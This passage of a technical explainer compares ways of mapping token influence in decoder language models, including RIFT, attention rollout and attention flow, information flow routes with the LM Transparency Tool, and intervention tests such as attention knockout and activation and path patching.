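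The second replacement also shows how noisy the labels are. Swapping "M" for "K" may affect the answer more than swapping it for "T", so no score can be expected to match the effects of a single swap perfectly. Across the datasets, the effects of the two replacements had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effects of a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, or 77 to 96 percent of the correlation between the two replacements. Its correlation with the average of the two, which is less noisy, was 0.52 to 0.68.

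Most of the prompts were synthetic. In single-hop lookup, the prompt contains records such as "river: M" among other text, and the model has to give the letter for one key. Two-hop lookup adds an intermediate word. In first-value recall, each key appears twice with different letters, and the model has to give the first. The remaining prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, all with one-word answers. For these, the label used the change in the answer's log-probability. The models were three versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

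Jin and colleagues at first expected effective resistance, which lets current spread over all routes as in an electrical circuit, to predict influence best. In an exploratory phase it failed, while the single best route did well. Because a score chosen this way might fit only the prompts used to choose it, they fixed the code, sample sizes and a decision rule before computing labels for new prompts. The rule required RIFT to beat token distance, rollout and attention flow in every dataset, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference above zero. RIFT met this requirement in all 27 comparisons, which covered 576 prompts in nine datasets of 64. The table shows average rank correlations with the labels.

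| Task | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Token distance | Agreement between two replacements | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 128 |
| Single-hop lookup | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.62 | 283 |
| First-value recall | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 131 |
| Two-hop lookup | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 34 |

Attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, so its heatmap would have looked much the same wherever the answer was in the text. In Llama, attention flow followed position less strongly, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.55 between the score and closeness to the answer. Rollout also followed position strongly, with correlations of −0.91 to −0.54.

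RIFT's advantage is convincing for these prompts, but much of it comes from separating tokens in the relevant records from the rest, which is easy. In the synthetic tasks, an indicator that only marks which tokens belong to those records correlates with the labels at 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT does. RIFT's result is still useful because, unlike the indicator, it doesn't require the relevant records to be identified in advance. Among the other tokens, however, RIFT's correlation falls to between 0.19 and 0.33. The effects there are small, and two replacements agree at only 0.29 to 0.43. RIFT did better on SQuAD, where it beat an indicator that marks the answer word and the question's words (0.68 and 0.67 against 0.61 and 0.60).

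The best route is also usually simple. For the token that held the answer, it was a single jump in 94 to 100% of prompts. The information stays at the token's position for some layers, moves once to the answer position, and stays there. In the synthetic tasks, 87% of the Qwen3 prompts had this jump at the same layer, the 20th of 28 in the smaller models. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model may read the answer at this layer, but they have not tested this by intervention.

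A single jump depends largely on one attention weight, averaged over heads. Taking the strongest weight from the answer position to each token, over all layers, did nearly as well as RIFT in some datasets, trailing by 0.03 to 0.05 in the Qwen3 base model and by up to 0.20 elsewhere. RIFT therefore seems to avoid the position bias mainly by using something close to raw attention at a well-chosen layer. RIFT should also give a high score to an attention sink, but the experiment provides little evidence about this because the 12 tokens in each prompt were words from the records, questions and surrounding text.

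The experiment covered only prompts of up to 307 tokens, models of up to 4 billion parameters, and single-token answers. Of the 576 prompts, 448 were synthetic. Jin and colleagues also compared RIFT only with the standard versions of rollout and attention flow, without the normalisation that Abnar and Zuidema recommended for decoders.

RIFT is fast enough to try on other cases. It scored every token of a prompt in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds, after the forward pass that produced the answer. Replacing tokens one at a time took 4.4 seconds per SQuAD prompt on Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds on Llama. But RIFT needs the attention weights from every layer, which the fast attention code in most deployed models doesn't return.

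### Normalised and generalised flow

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, had already tried to remove the position bias from attention flow. They require every source to get the same flow when all attention weights are equal. With equal weights, the flow is c(t − s + 1), so dividing by t − s + 1 would achieve this. The divisor they print is 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens, n the position to predict and m the source. The two m's cancel, so the divisor is the same for every source and would leave the ranking unchanged. This may be a misprint, so the formula is worth checking before implementing the method.

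Metzger and colleagues still saw a heavy bias towards the first token in GPT-2 and the conversational model DialogPT, whatever the input. They suggest that DialogPT may have learned to attend to the first token because it trained on Reddit threads, where many messages are only a few words long. Attention sinks and the route count are more likely causes, since GPT-2 has the same bias without that training data.

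Dividing by t − s + 1 may not be enough either. The correction works for equal edges, but attention weights in a trained model are far from equal. Where the flow equals the sum of last-layer edges, it always lies between 0.5 and 1, because the residual connection alone gives the answer position's edge to itself a strength of at least 0.5. Because the flow varies so little there, dividing it by the distance gives a score that mostly follows distance and would tend to favour the latest tokens instead of the earliest.

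*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) is a more ambitious revision of attention flow. In its best version, an edge's capacity is the attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, keeping only positive products and averaging them over heads. The capacity therefore depends on the output being explained, whereas rollout and ordinary attention flow use the same edge weights for every output.

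When all sources share one flow problem, it can have more than one solution. Metzger and colleagues give an example in which a position attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and the next layer attends to that position with a weight of only 0.5. Either token could supply the full flow of 0.5, or the two could share it in any proportion. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a term that penalises completely full or empty edges, which leaves exactly one solution. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, a way of dividing a total fairly between contributors. The total here is the flow through the graph, so the proof guarantees a fair division of flow but doesn't show that the flow matches causal effect.

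To test this, they masked the highest-scoring tokens in texts from five classification datasets and measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell. Their method caused the largest drop on four of the datasets and did slightly worse than two other methods on the fifth, Yelp reviews. On SST-2, the average drop was 0.427 for their method, compared with 0.371 for ordinary attention flow, 0.348 for raw attention and 0.322 for rollout. Rollout did worse than raw attention on every dataset except IMDb, which is a reason not to assume that it improves on raw weights, even in encoders.

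These were all encoder models without a causal mask, so every token had the same number of routes to the output and this kind of position bias didn't arise. The results support using gradients as capacities, but they don't show whether generalised flow would avoid the bias in a decoder.

### Rollout with measured residual strength

The best evidence for rollout in decoders comes from replacing the one-half in the formula for edge strength. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) use a weight λ measured in each layer instead, so the edge strengths are (1 − λ) × identity + λ × attention. They calculate λ from the lengths of the vectors before and after the attention output is added to the residual stream. If the old vectors have length 10 and attention adds vectors of length 1 in the same direction, λ is about 0.09.

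The difference compounds over many layers. The route on which information stays at the last position through 28 layers has a weight of at least (1 − λ)²⁸. This lower bound is about 7% when λ is 0.09, but only about four billionths when λ is 0.5. Fixing λ at 0.5 therefore makes a deep model appear to have lost, through mixing, nearly all the information that the last position started with.

Herasimchyk and colleagues identify three competing effects across the layers. The causal mask shifts rollout towards early tokens, while strong residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards recent ones. Together these effects often produce a U-shape, with high influence at the start and end of the text and less in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) independently derives a U-shape by including residual connections.

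They compared this prediction with ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. For each token position, they averaged the gradient of the predicted token's probability over many 256-token texts to get an influence profile. They then measured how far influence would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to turn the rollout profile into the gradient profile. The average distance was 0.62 for rollout without residual connections, 0.60 with the fixed one-half, and 0.09 with measured λ, which came closest in all 30 comparisons.

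The result doesn't depend on gradients alone. When Herasimchyk and colleagues also set each token's input vector to zero and recorded the change in the predicted token's logit, the average distance was 0.10. In another experiment, they multiplied every attention layer's output by 0.8 or 1.2. Rollout correctly predicted whether influence on the first and last tokens would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although the changes were generally smaller than predicted and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

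### How both results can hold

Rollout with the fixed one-half failed in both 2026 experiments. Jin and colleagues found that it mostly encodes position. Herasimchyk and colleagues also saw it fail, but found that a different version of rollout closely matches measured influence.

They also tried to predict different things. Herasimchyk and colleagues wanted to predict the average influence of each position over a collection of texts. Averaging largely removes the effects of particular words, so a score can do very well using position alone. For the half of their models whose position encoding allowed it, they removed the content of the text from the attention weights. The resulting rollout is the same for every text apart from the measured λ, which they also average, so it can't show whether "monkey" or "boat" mattered more in a particular paragraph.

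Jin and colleagues wanted that kind of ranking within one prompt. They placed the relevant records throughout the text, and the labels were almost uncorrelated with position (−0.19 to 0.12 across the datasets), so a perfectly accurate average profile would have scored close to zero on this test.

The measure of influence may also account for some of the difference. Replacing a word with another of the same kind shows whether the model used that particular word. Gradients measure the model's response to a tiny change in the word's vector, and setting the vector to zero removes all the information it carries. When Jin and colleagues used gradient-based labels instead of replacements, rollout matched or outperformed RIFT on two of their seven synthetic datasets.

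Neither paper tests rollout with measured λ on the ranking of words within a prompt. Measured λ could rank them better than the fixed one-half, but a good average profile is no evidence that it would. Anyone using a rollout or flow map of a decoder can check it by computing the rank correlation between its scores and the tokens' positions. If the correlation is close to 1 or −1, the map would look much the same for a different text of the same length, so it can't explain why the model gave this answer.

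## Choosing a tool and knowing what it leaves out

Rollout and similar methods give each source token one score but don't show the route its influence takes through the model. Several tools draw that route, but all of them have to leave out most of the attention edges. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers of 32 heads, so even a 20-token prompt produces more than 200,000 edges. A tool's rule for choosing which edges to draw can change the picture as much as its definition of an edge.

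Meta's LM Transparency Tool probably covers more of the model than any other tool. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) describe it as an open-source program that traces a prediction back through attention heads and MLP layers. It relies on a method from Ferrando and Voita's *Information Flow Routes* (2024), which is the source of most possible errors in interpreting the tool's visualisation.

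### How information flow routes score an edge

The graph has two nodes per layer at each position, one for the residual stream after attention and one for it after the MLP. The node after attention is the sum of the previous residual vector and one vector for each pair of head and source position, which is the αf(x) that Kobayashi and colleagues measure. The node after the MLP is the sum of the previous residual vector and the MLP's output. The graph therefore includes MLP layers, which a map of attention alone omits.

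Ferrando and Voita score each vector z by how close it lies to the sum y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors in the sum, so the importances at a node add up to 1.

For instance, suppose the old residual vector at "speak" in the "The French speak" example is (1, 2). Adding the head's three moved vectors gives (1.80, 3.07), whose entries total 4.87.

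| Vector in the sum | Entries | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old residual vector | (1, 2) | 1.87 | 3.00 | 0.62 |
| From "The" | (0.07, 0) | 4.80 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| From "French" | (0.73, 0.98) | 3.16 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| From "speak" | (0, 0.09) | 4.78 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

"The" has the largest attention weight, 0.67, but its importance is only 0.01. For a full layer, the method adds up the importances of all heads that link the same two positions. It counts the old residual vector towards the edge from a position to itself.

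All the vectors in this example point in roughly the same direction as the sum, but the measure misses vectors that point the other way. If the old vector is (5, 0) and a head adds (−2, 0), the sum is (3, 0). The head's vector is 5 away from the sum, which is more than the sum's own length of 3, so its proximity is zero. The head removed 40% of the old vector, but the drawing would give it no edge. A map of vector lengths would show the head's contribution. This could matter for heads that suppress a token, such as some in GPT-2.

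Like rollout's edge strengths, the importances don't depend on which output the user wants to explain, so the graph would be the same whether the user compared "French" with "Dutch" or "quickly" with "slowly".

The algorithm builds the graph by starting from the final vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. It keeps every edge into that node whose importance exceeds a threshold, then repeats this for the nodes at the other ends of those edges until it reaches the input. Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.04 for their drawings of GPT-2 and 0.01 for Llama 2.

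### What the threshold removes

Suppose that at some node the old residual vector has an importance of 0.55, one edge from "Mary" has 0.05, and forty other edges have 0.01 each. A threshold of 0.04 removes all forty and leaves the edge from "Mary" as the only attention edge in the picture, although the forty had a combined importance of 0.4, eight times that of "Mary". Ferrando and Voita then rescale what is left to add up to 1, so the two remaining edges show 0.92 and 0.08, even though they made up only 0.6 of the total before the cut.

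A threshold works well when one or two sources dominate, but badly when the evidence is spread out, as it might be in a long review where many words each weakly indicate the sentiment.

The order of thresholding and adding can also matter. Ferrando and Voita applied the threshold to each head's edge before adding up the heads that link the same two positions. If twenty heads each carry 0.01 from "Mary", the combined edge would have an importance of 0.2, but a threshold above 0.01 removes all twenty before they are added. They did not notice significant differences from this choice in their experiments, but it's easy to check on a new model.

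The algorithm also applies the threshold to each step separately, whereas rollout multiplies the strengths along a route. Suppose a token's information reaches the answer position through two jumps of 0.05 each, with almost nothing lost between them. Both jumps pass a threshold of 0.04, although their product is only 0.0025. A single direct jump of 0.03 fails, although it is twelve times as strong as that product. A line that reaches the bottom of the graph therefore shows that every step on the route passed the threshold, but not how much the token contributed overall.

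The method splits attention into many small vectors but treats each MLP layer's output as one piece, so an MLP usually scores as more important than any single attention head. Ferrando and Voita suggest that users could set separate thresholds for MLPs and heads, but they did not try this.

The simplest precaution is to redraw the graph at several thresholds and see which edges appear or disappear. Showing the share of importance that the threshold removed next to each node would also help. In the example with "Mary", a label reading "40% not shown" would prevent most of the misunderstanding.

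### Reading the LM Transparency Tool

The tool draws positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Circles stand for the residual stream, green lines for attention edges and purple squares for MLP layers. A user clicks the triangle above a position to see the routes behind the prediction made there, and can adjust the threshold in a side menu.

Clicking a green line shows which head contributed most to it. The tool then draws two heatmaps for that head, one of attention weights and one of contributions. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, while each row of contributions adds up to the head's importance at that position. A head with a sharp attention pattern but little effect on the residual stream therefore looks pale in the contribution heatmap. If the two heatmaps disagree, the contribution heatmap is the better guide to what the head moved.

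Clicking a circle applies the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's final output matrix, as if the model had stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The tool also lists tokens that a particular head, MLP layer or neuron promotes or suppresses. In one example from Tufanov and colleagues, the model OPT-125m has to complete the end date of a war that began in 1732, and an MLP layer promotes numbers greater than 32.

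Some lines will appear for almost any text. Ferrando and Voita ran 1,000 ordinary web sentences through Llama 2 and found several heads that mostly carry information from the previous token. Nearly all of these were by far the most important heads in their layers. Other important heads in the early layers joined the pieces of split words. So a line from the previous token is weak evidence about a particular prediction.

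In most layers, the residual stream of the first full stop in a text receives almost nothing from any head or MLP, and later tokens attend to it much as they do to the start marker. This happened even with the full stop in "St. Thomas", which doesn't end a sentence. A line from an early full stop therefore probably indicates an attention sink rather than sensitivity to punctuation.

The program supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add any other model supported by TransformerLens, a library for reading a model's internal values. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters on one machine. One use they suggest is checking whether a model solves mathematical problems by calculation or from memory. Users may well find evidence for an answer with the tool, but they can't confirm it, because the tool can't change the model's internal values.

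### Comparison with patching

The evidence for the method comes mainly from two tasks for which researchers had already used activation patching to find the relevant heads in GPT-2. In one, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it has to complete a year with a number higher than the one given, as in the war example.

In both tasks, the heads that patching had found were among the most important in the information flow routes, which also contained many other heads. For the task with names, Ferrando and Voita compared the original prompts with prompts that contained three different names, and the generic heads disappeared from the difference. This is good evidence that the method finds relevant heads. But Ferrando and Voita counted how often each head appeared in the graph and did not test the graph's edges between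 positions, which a reader of the picture sees.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, reports a similar experience. It used information flow routes alongside path patching, a version of patching that targets particular connections. The two methods gave consistent results on the study's main claims. The routes tended to include more generic components and form larger circuits, but they didn't require pairs of nearly identical prompts.

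In the task with years, an earlier study had used patching with prompts ending in "01" as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for these prompts too, presumably because the model still has to avoid "00". With "00" as the contrast, those heads became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile and its results subjective. That seems too strong, because patching measures how the model's processing differs between two prompts, so changing one prompt changes what is measured. Their finding does show that a patching result means little unless the contrast is stated.

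The claim that information flow routes are about 100 times faster rests on one comparison. The method took 5 seconds on 50 examples of the task with names. ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by patching connections and keeping those that matter, took 8 minutes on a single graphics processor according to its developers, which makes the ratio 96. The saving is large, but ACDC uses that time to run interventions, which information flow routes don't do. Ferrando and Voita mention faster approximations to patching but did not time them. The comparison therefore supports using the method to find candidates quickly, but it gives little indication of how long confirming them would take.

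### Four other tools

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) draws a model as a flow graph that goes down to single neurons, and labels each node using the logit lens. Katz and Belinkov present it as a way to speed up research that would otherwise start from large tables. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots the queries and keys of many texts together. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) draws bands that widen with the amount of flow and lets the user edit the model's internal vectors. *Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025) combines attention arcs with a plot of how each token's vector changes across layers.

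| Tool | What an edge encodes | What the tool filters out | Can the user intervene? | Models shown | Evaluation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISIT, by Katz and Belinkov | Attention weight, neuron activation or vector length, depending on the step | All but the highest-scoring edges at each step | No | GPT-2; the code also supports GPT-J | Comparison with known heads on one prompt; statistics on 100 factual prompts |
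| AttentionViz, by Yeh and colleagues | One head's attention weight | All but the two largest weights per token in the scatterplot; optionally the first token | No | BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, an image model | Interviews with four experts |
| InTraVisTo, by Brunello and colleagues | Share of the flow traced back from the output | Optionally, all but the largest attention edges | Yes, by inserting a token's vector at any layer and position | Mistral 7B | Worked examples |
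| Semantic Pathway, by Singh and Mueller | One layer's attention weight, averaged over heads | Tokens with little total attention; layers where the vector changes little | No | GPT-2 | The developers' own observations |

For a single prediction, the LM Transparency Tool is the best starting point of the five because it computes its edges from vectors and includes the MLP layers. BertViz is simpler for looking at one head on one text. None of these tools shows why a head attended to a particular source. That requires methods such as circuit tracing, which break vectors down into recognisable concepts.

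VISIT gives more detail, but it shows only the most active neurons, on the assumption that they determine the prediction. Katz and Belinkov warn that they can't rule out a role for less active neurons, and that hiding them "might give misleading conclusions". They also found that each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium has at least one neuron that ranks among the 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons appear to have little effect on which token the model predicts, so VISIT can show them in place of neurons that matter.

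The labels can also mislead, because each one describes a vector on its own, not what the vector does in combination with others. In one layer of GPT-2, on the prompt about Mary and John, the logit lens labels the attention output "John" and gives "Mary" a probability of about 2%. After the model adds this output to the residual stream, the probability of "Mary" is almost 93%. Katz and Belinkov did not use interventions themselves, but recommend them for checking what the graph suggests.

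AttentionViz is the best of these tools for checking whether a head behaves the same way across many texts. It places each query near the keys it matches, so a regular attention pattern produces a recognisable shape, such as a spiral for a head that attends to a neighbouring token. These distances only approximate the query-key product. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. Flattening the vectors into two or three dimensions distorts the distances further, and one of the experts Yeh and colleagues interviewed doubted whether to trust the resulting shapes. The tool leaves out value vectors, so it shows where a head attends but not what information it moves. If the user hides the first token, the tool rescales the other weights, which can make a nearly inactive head look active.

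InTraVisTo calculates flow backwards from the output. At each layer, it compares the lengths of the attention output and the old residual vector to decide how much of the flow came through attention. It then divides that part among the sources by their attention weights, averaged over heads. With its default settings, this amounts to rollout with a measured residual strength, much like the version that Herasimchyk and colleagues tested. It is just as unproven for ranking the words within one prompt, and an attention sink will get a wide band, as in ordinary rollout.

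Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an error. They asked Mistral 7B to reverse 13843234, and it answered 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the point where the model went wrong, the output of the MLP in the 29th of 32 layers decoded to the correct digit, 8. This MLP received 1.7% of the flow, while the other parts of the layer each received at least 1.8%. They suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to carry it forward, though the difference in flow is too small to be strong evidence for this.

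They then replaced a "3" with an "8" inside the model, which corrected the order of the digits but added an extra 3 at the end. Being able to make this kind of intervention from the picture is useful. However, inserting the vector for "8" will often make a model output "8" whatever caused the original mistake, so the experiment doesn't show that the 29th layer caused it.

Semantic Pathway is the hardest tool to recommend for tracing influence. It scores a source token by averaging the selected token's attention to it over heads and summing over layers, which ignores mixing between positions and the length of the vectors. Singh and Mueller observe that the first token often remains a strong influence. In GPT-2, this is more likely an attention sink than the contextual anchor they describe. At the average weight that Ran-Milo and colleagues measured for the first position, it would receive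 4.5 of the 12 available points from layers 4 to 11 alone.

Another of Singh and Mueller's observations is probably an artefact. They report that an earlier token's vectors shift as the model generates more text, and they attribute this to the model recomputing the vectors at each step. But GPT-2's causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions, so recomputing the vectors should give the same result. The shift may come from t-SNE, which flattens the vectors for display and can place the same vector differently when the other points change. Singh and Mueller do say that distances in the plot need cautious interpretation and that the influence scores may not reflect causal attribution.

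### Getting the data out of the model

The LM Transparency Tool reads the residual stream before and after every attention and MLP layer, each layer's output, the attention weights, the vectors each head moves and the activity of individual neurons. It needs a model with downloadable weights and software that exposes the model's internal values.

Standard software often doesn't expose the attention weights. Most models run on fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, which calculate the softmax and the weighted sum in small blocks and never store the full matrix of weights. To get the weights, a user has to switch to a slower implementation that stores the matrix, such as the "eager" setting in Hugging Face's transformers library.

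Memory then becomes the main limit, because each attention matrix grows with the square of the text's length. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 1,024 heads. At two bytes per number, their matrices take up about 2 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and 33 gigabytes for 4,000, which is more than twice the size of the model. The same number of heads would need about 20 terabytes for 100,000 tokens. The vectors that the heads move take up far more memory, with 4,096 numbers for every attention weight, so a program has to calculate them in pieces.

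Storing all of this is often unnecessary. A map of what a single position attends to needs only one row of each matrix, or about 0.2 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens and 1,024 heads. A program can also save the queries and keys, whose size grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and recalculate rows as needed. This works well for information flow routes because the algorithm visits only positions that passed the threshold.

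Hybrid models use softmax attention in some layers and replace it in the others with linear attention or state-space layers, which both compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state. If only one layer in four uses softmax attention, an ordinary attention map omits three quarters of the layers that move information between positions, so a missing line doesn't mean that no information moved. A model's configuration file usually lists the type of each layer and is worth checking before drawing a map.

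It may still be possible to map the other layers. In the simplest form of linear attention, the output is still a sum of earlier value vectors, each multiplied by the product of a query and a key. One can calculate and draw these multipliers, but they may be negative and need not add up to 1, so they can't share a colour scale with softmax weights. In more elaborate versions, the model also decays or overwrites parts of the state as it reads, so the map has to account for every change to the state between the source and the destination. It may be easier to change the source token and measure the effect at the destination.

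Outsiders can study a closed model only by changing its input, because the companies that sell access usually return text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, but no internal values. Deleting or replacing words in the prompt and recording how the answer changes measures each word's causal effect, but doesn't show how that effect travels through the model. A map made by running the same prompt through an open model may not apply to the closed one, which may have reached the same answer in another way.

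## Testing a drawn edge by intervention

Anyone who has a model's weights can cut a single edge and see whether the output changes. The earlier prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is a good one to practice on, because researchers have studied GPT-2 small on this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), in unusual detail. Suppose an influence map of the prompt has a thick line from "Mary" to the final "to".

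The test starts by turning that line into a prediction that could fail. For example, if the heads in the last three layers can no longer attend from the final position to "Mary", the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" will fall by at least half, while blocking other edges of similar weight will lower it much less. Unlike "the model uses 'Mary'", this prediction specifies the route, the output measure, the size of the effect and a control. Writing it down before running the test helps because GPT-2 small has 144 heads and there are several possible output measures, so some combination will probably show a large effect by chance.

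The next choice is the intervention. The four common ones test different claims.

| Intervention | What the experimenter changes | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the source token | One word of the prompt | The output depends on this word, by whatever route |
| Attention knockout | The scores between two positions in chosen layers | Something the output needs passes directly between these positions in these layers |
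| Activation patching | One internal value, copied from a run on another prompt | This value carries the difference between the two prompts |
| Path patching | What one component passes to one other component | The difference travels from this sender through this receiver |

### Replacing the source token

In the test that takes the least compute, the experimenter replaces "Mary" with another one-token name, such as "Alice", so that every later word keeps its position, and runs the model again. The change in the logit difference is the total effect of the replacement. If it is close to zero, the edge probably doesn't matter for this output, unless effects along several routes cancel out. A large effect is only weak support for the drawn edge, because information about the name could have reached the final position through other words.

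The choice of replacement determines what the comparison can detect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare replacements for IOI prompts. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary", the first name in the text, to "John", the second. Both the name and its position therefore change. Using "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" instead also makes "John" the answer but keeps the answer in first place, so the comparison no longer detects position. Neither replacement can reveal a component that only encodes that the answer should be a name, because that is also true of the original prompt.

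### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced attention knockout to find where information moves when a model recalls a fact. If a prediction depends on an edge, blocking that edge should damage the prediction.

The experimenter runs the prompt unchanged and records the logit difference. In a second run, they set the score between the query at "to" and the key at "Mary" to minus infinity before the softmax in every chosen layer, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. Most researchers block all heads in a layer, as in the formula in *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the version for a single head.

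*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), among others, describes the intervention as setting the attention weights to zero. Doing this after the softmax differs from masking before it, because the remaining weights then add up to less than 1, which never happens in a normal run of a softmax model. Masking before the softmax avoids this but, as in the example with "French", shifts the blocked weight to the other positions. If the edge had a weight of w, masking multiplies every other weight in that row by 1/(1 − w), so cutting an edge of weight 0.9 multiplies the others by ten.

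For example, suppose a head puts attention weights of 0.6 on "Mary", 0.3 on "John" and 0.1 on the first token, an attention sink. A full weight on "Mary" would add 5 to the logit difference, a full weight on "John" would subtract 5, and the sink adds nothing. The head normally contributes 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Zeroing the weight on "Mary" after the softmax changes the contribution to −1.5, a drop of 3. Masking the score for "Mary" before the softmax raises the weight on "John" to 0.75 and changes the contribution to −3.75, a drop of 5.25. The extra 2.25 comes from the added weight on "John". If the rest of the weight had been on the sink, the two versions would have given the same result. Running both, or at least checking where the weight went, is therefore worthwhile.

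A knockout also leaves indirect routes open. The name might move from "Mary" to "store" in an early layer and from "store" to "to" in a later one, without using the blocked edge. Blocking a single layer is an even weaker test, because the same two positions can pass the information in the next layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) blocks edges in the last two layers together to limit this problem. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks windows of four consecutive layers and, separately, all layers at once. If blocking all layers has a large effect but blocking any single window does not, the model can probably move the information at several depths. A large effect doesn't prove that the word at the blocked position mattered, because that position can also hold information from earlier words.

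### Activation patching

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs on two prompts. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves the model's internal values, then runs a corrupted prompt in which a key word is different. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one internal value with its saved counterpart. If the model returns to its original answer, the saved value carried enough of the difference between the prompts to restore that answer.

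Zhang and Nanda report the effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching, the patch has closed half the gap.

The patched value can be a whole residual stream vector at one position, or the output of one MLP layer or head. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components. For the edge from "Mary" to "to", one can patch each position separately, layer by layer. Restoring the vector at "Mary" should bring the answer back in the early layers, and restoring the vector at "to" should do so in the late layers. The layers in between are good candidates for a knockout. Patching alone can't confirm the edge, because it shows that the information reached "to" by some layer but not where it came from.

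### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component. Path patching limits the change to one receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, used it to find out which heads affect each other directly. To test whether head A affects the output through head B, the experimenter:

1. runs the original prompt and an alternative one, and saves the outputs of all heads;
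2. runs the original prompt with A's output from the alternative prompt, holds the other heads at their original outputs, and records what B would have computed;
3. runs the original prompt once more with B set to the recorded value, and compares the logit difference with the original.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step removes every route from A to B that passes through a third head. MLP layers are not held fixed, so a route that passes only through them still counts as direct.

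Heimersheim and Nanda give a case in which path patching is necessary. A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Ordinary patching gives the same result for both arrangements, but path patching can distinguish them.

The method also works for a line between two positions. The sender is then the vector at "Mary" and the receiver is a head at "to". To test what the head copies, one can pass the changed vector only to the head's values and keep the attention weights fixed.

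Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They run the paths thought to matter on the original prompt and all others on a different prompt, then measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. They tested induction heads this way in a two-layer model with only attention heads. In the simplest account, a previous-token head supplies the keys, while the queries and values come straight from the tokens. On their scale, 0% means an account is no more accurate than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it gives the same loss as the full model on every example. The simplest account scored 28%, which rose to 49% when they added paths through first-layer heads that read their own position and dropped some paths that read earlier tokens. The usual drawing of an induction head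 therefore leaves out much of what these heads use, at least in this model.

### Noise or a matched prompt

Some well-known studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with similar ones of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in windows of five layers. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with matched replacements. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

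Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing the information. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the answer in the IOI task, called name movers, normally give the answer an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers kept this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. When they added noise to that token instead, the weights on the two names were 0.26 and 0.21, so the heads hardly distinguished between them. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so a correct explanation could fail a test that uses noise.

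Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but matched replacements seem the better default. Noise is an option when no similar word has the same number of tokens, though its strength needs checking. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than the original studies used.

The choice of which word to replace can matter just as much. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name movers when they replaced the second "John". They detected all three with almost every variant of the method when they changed both names in the first clause.

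### Restoring or corrupting

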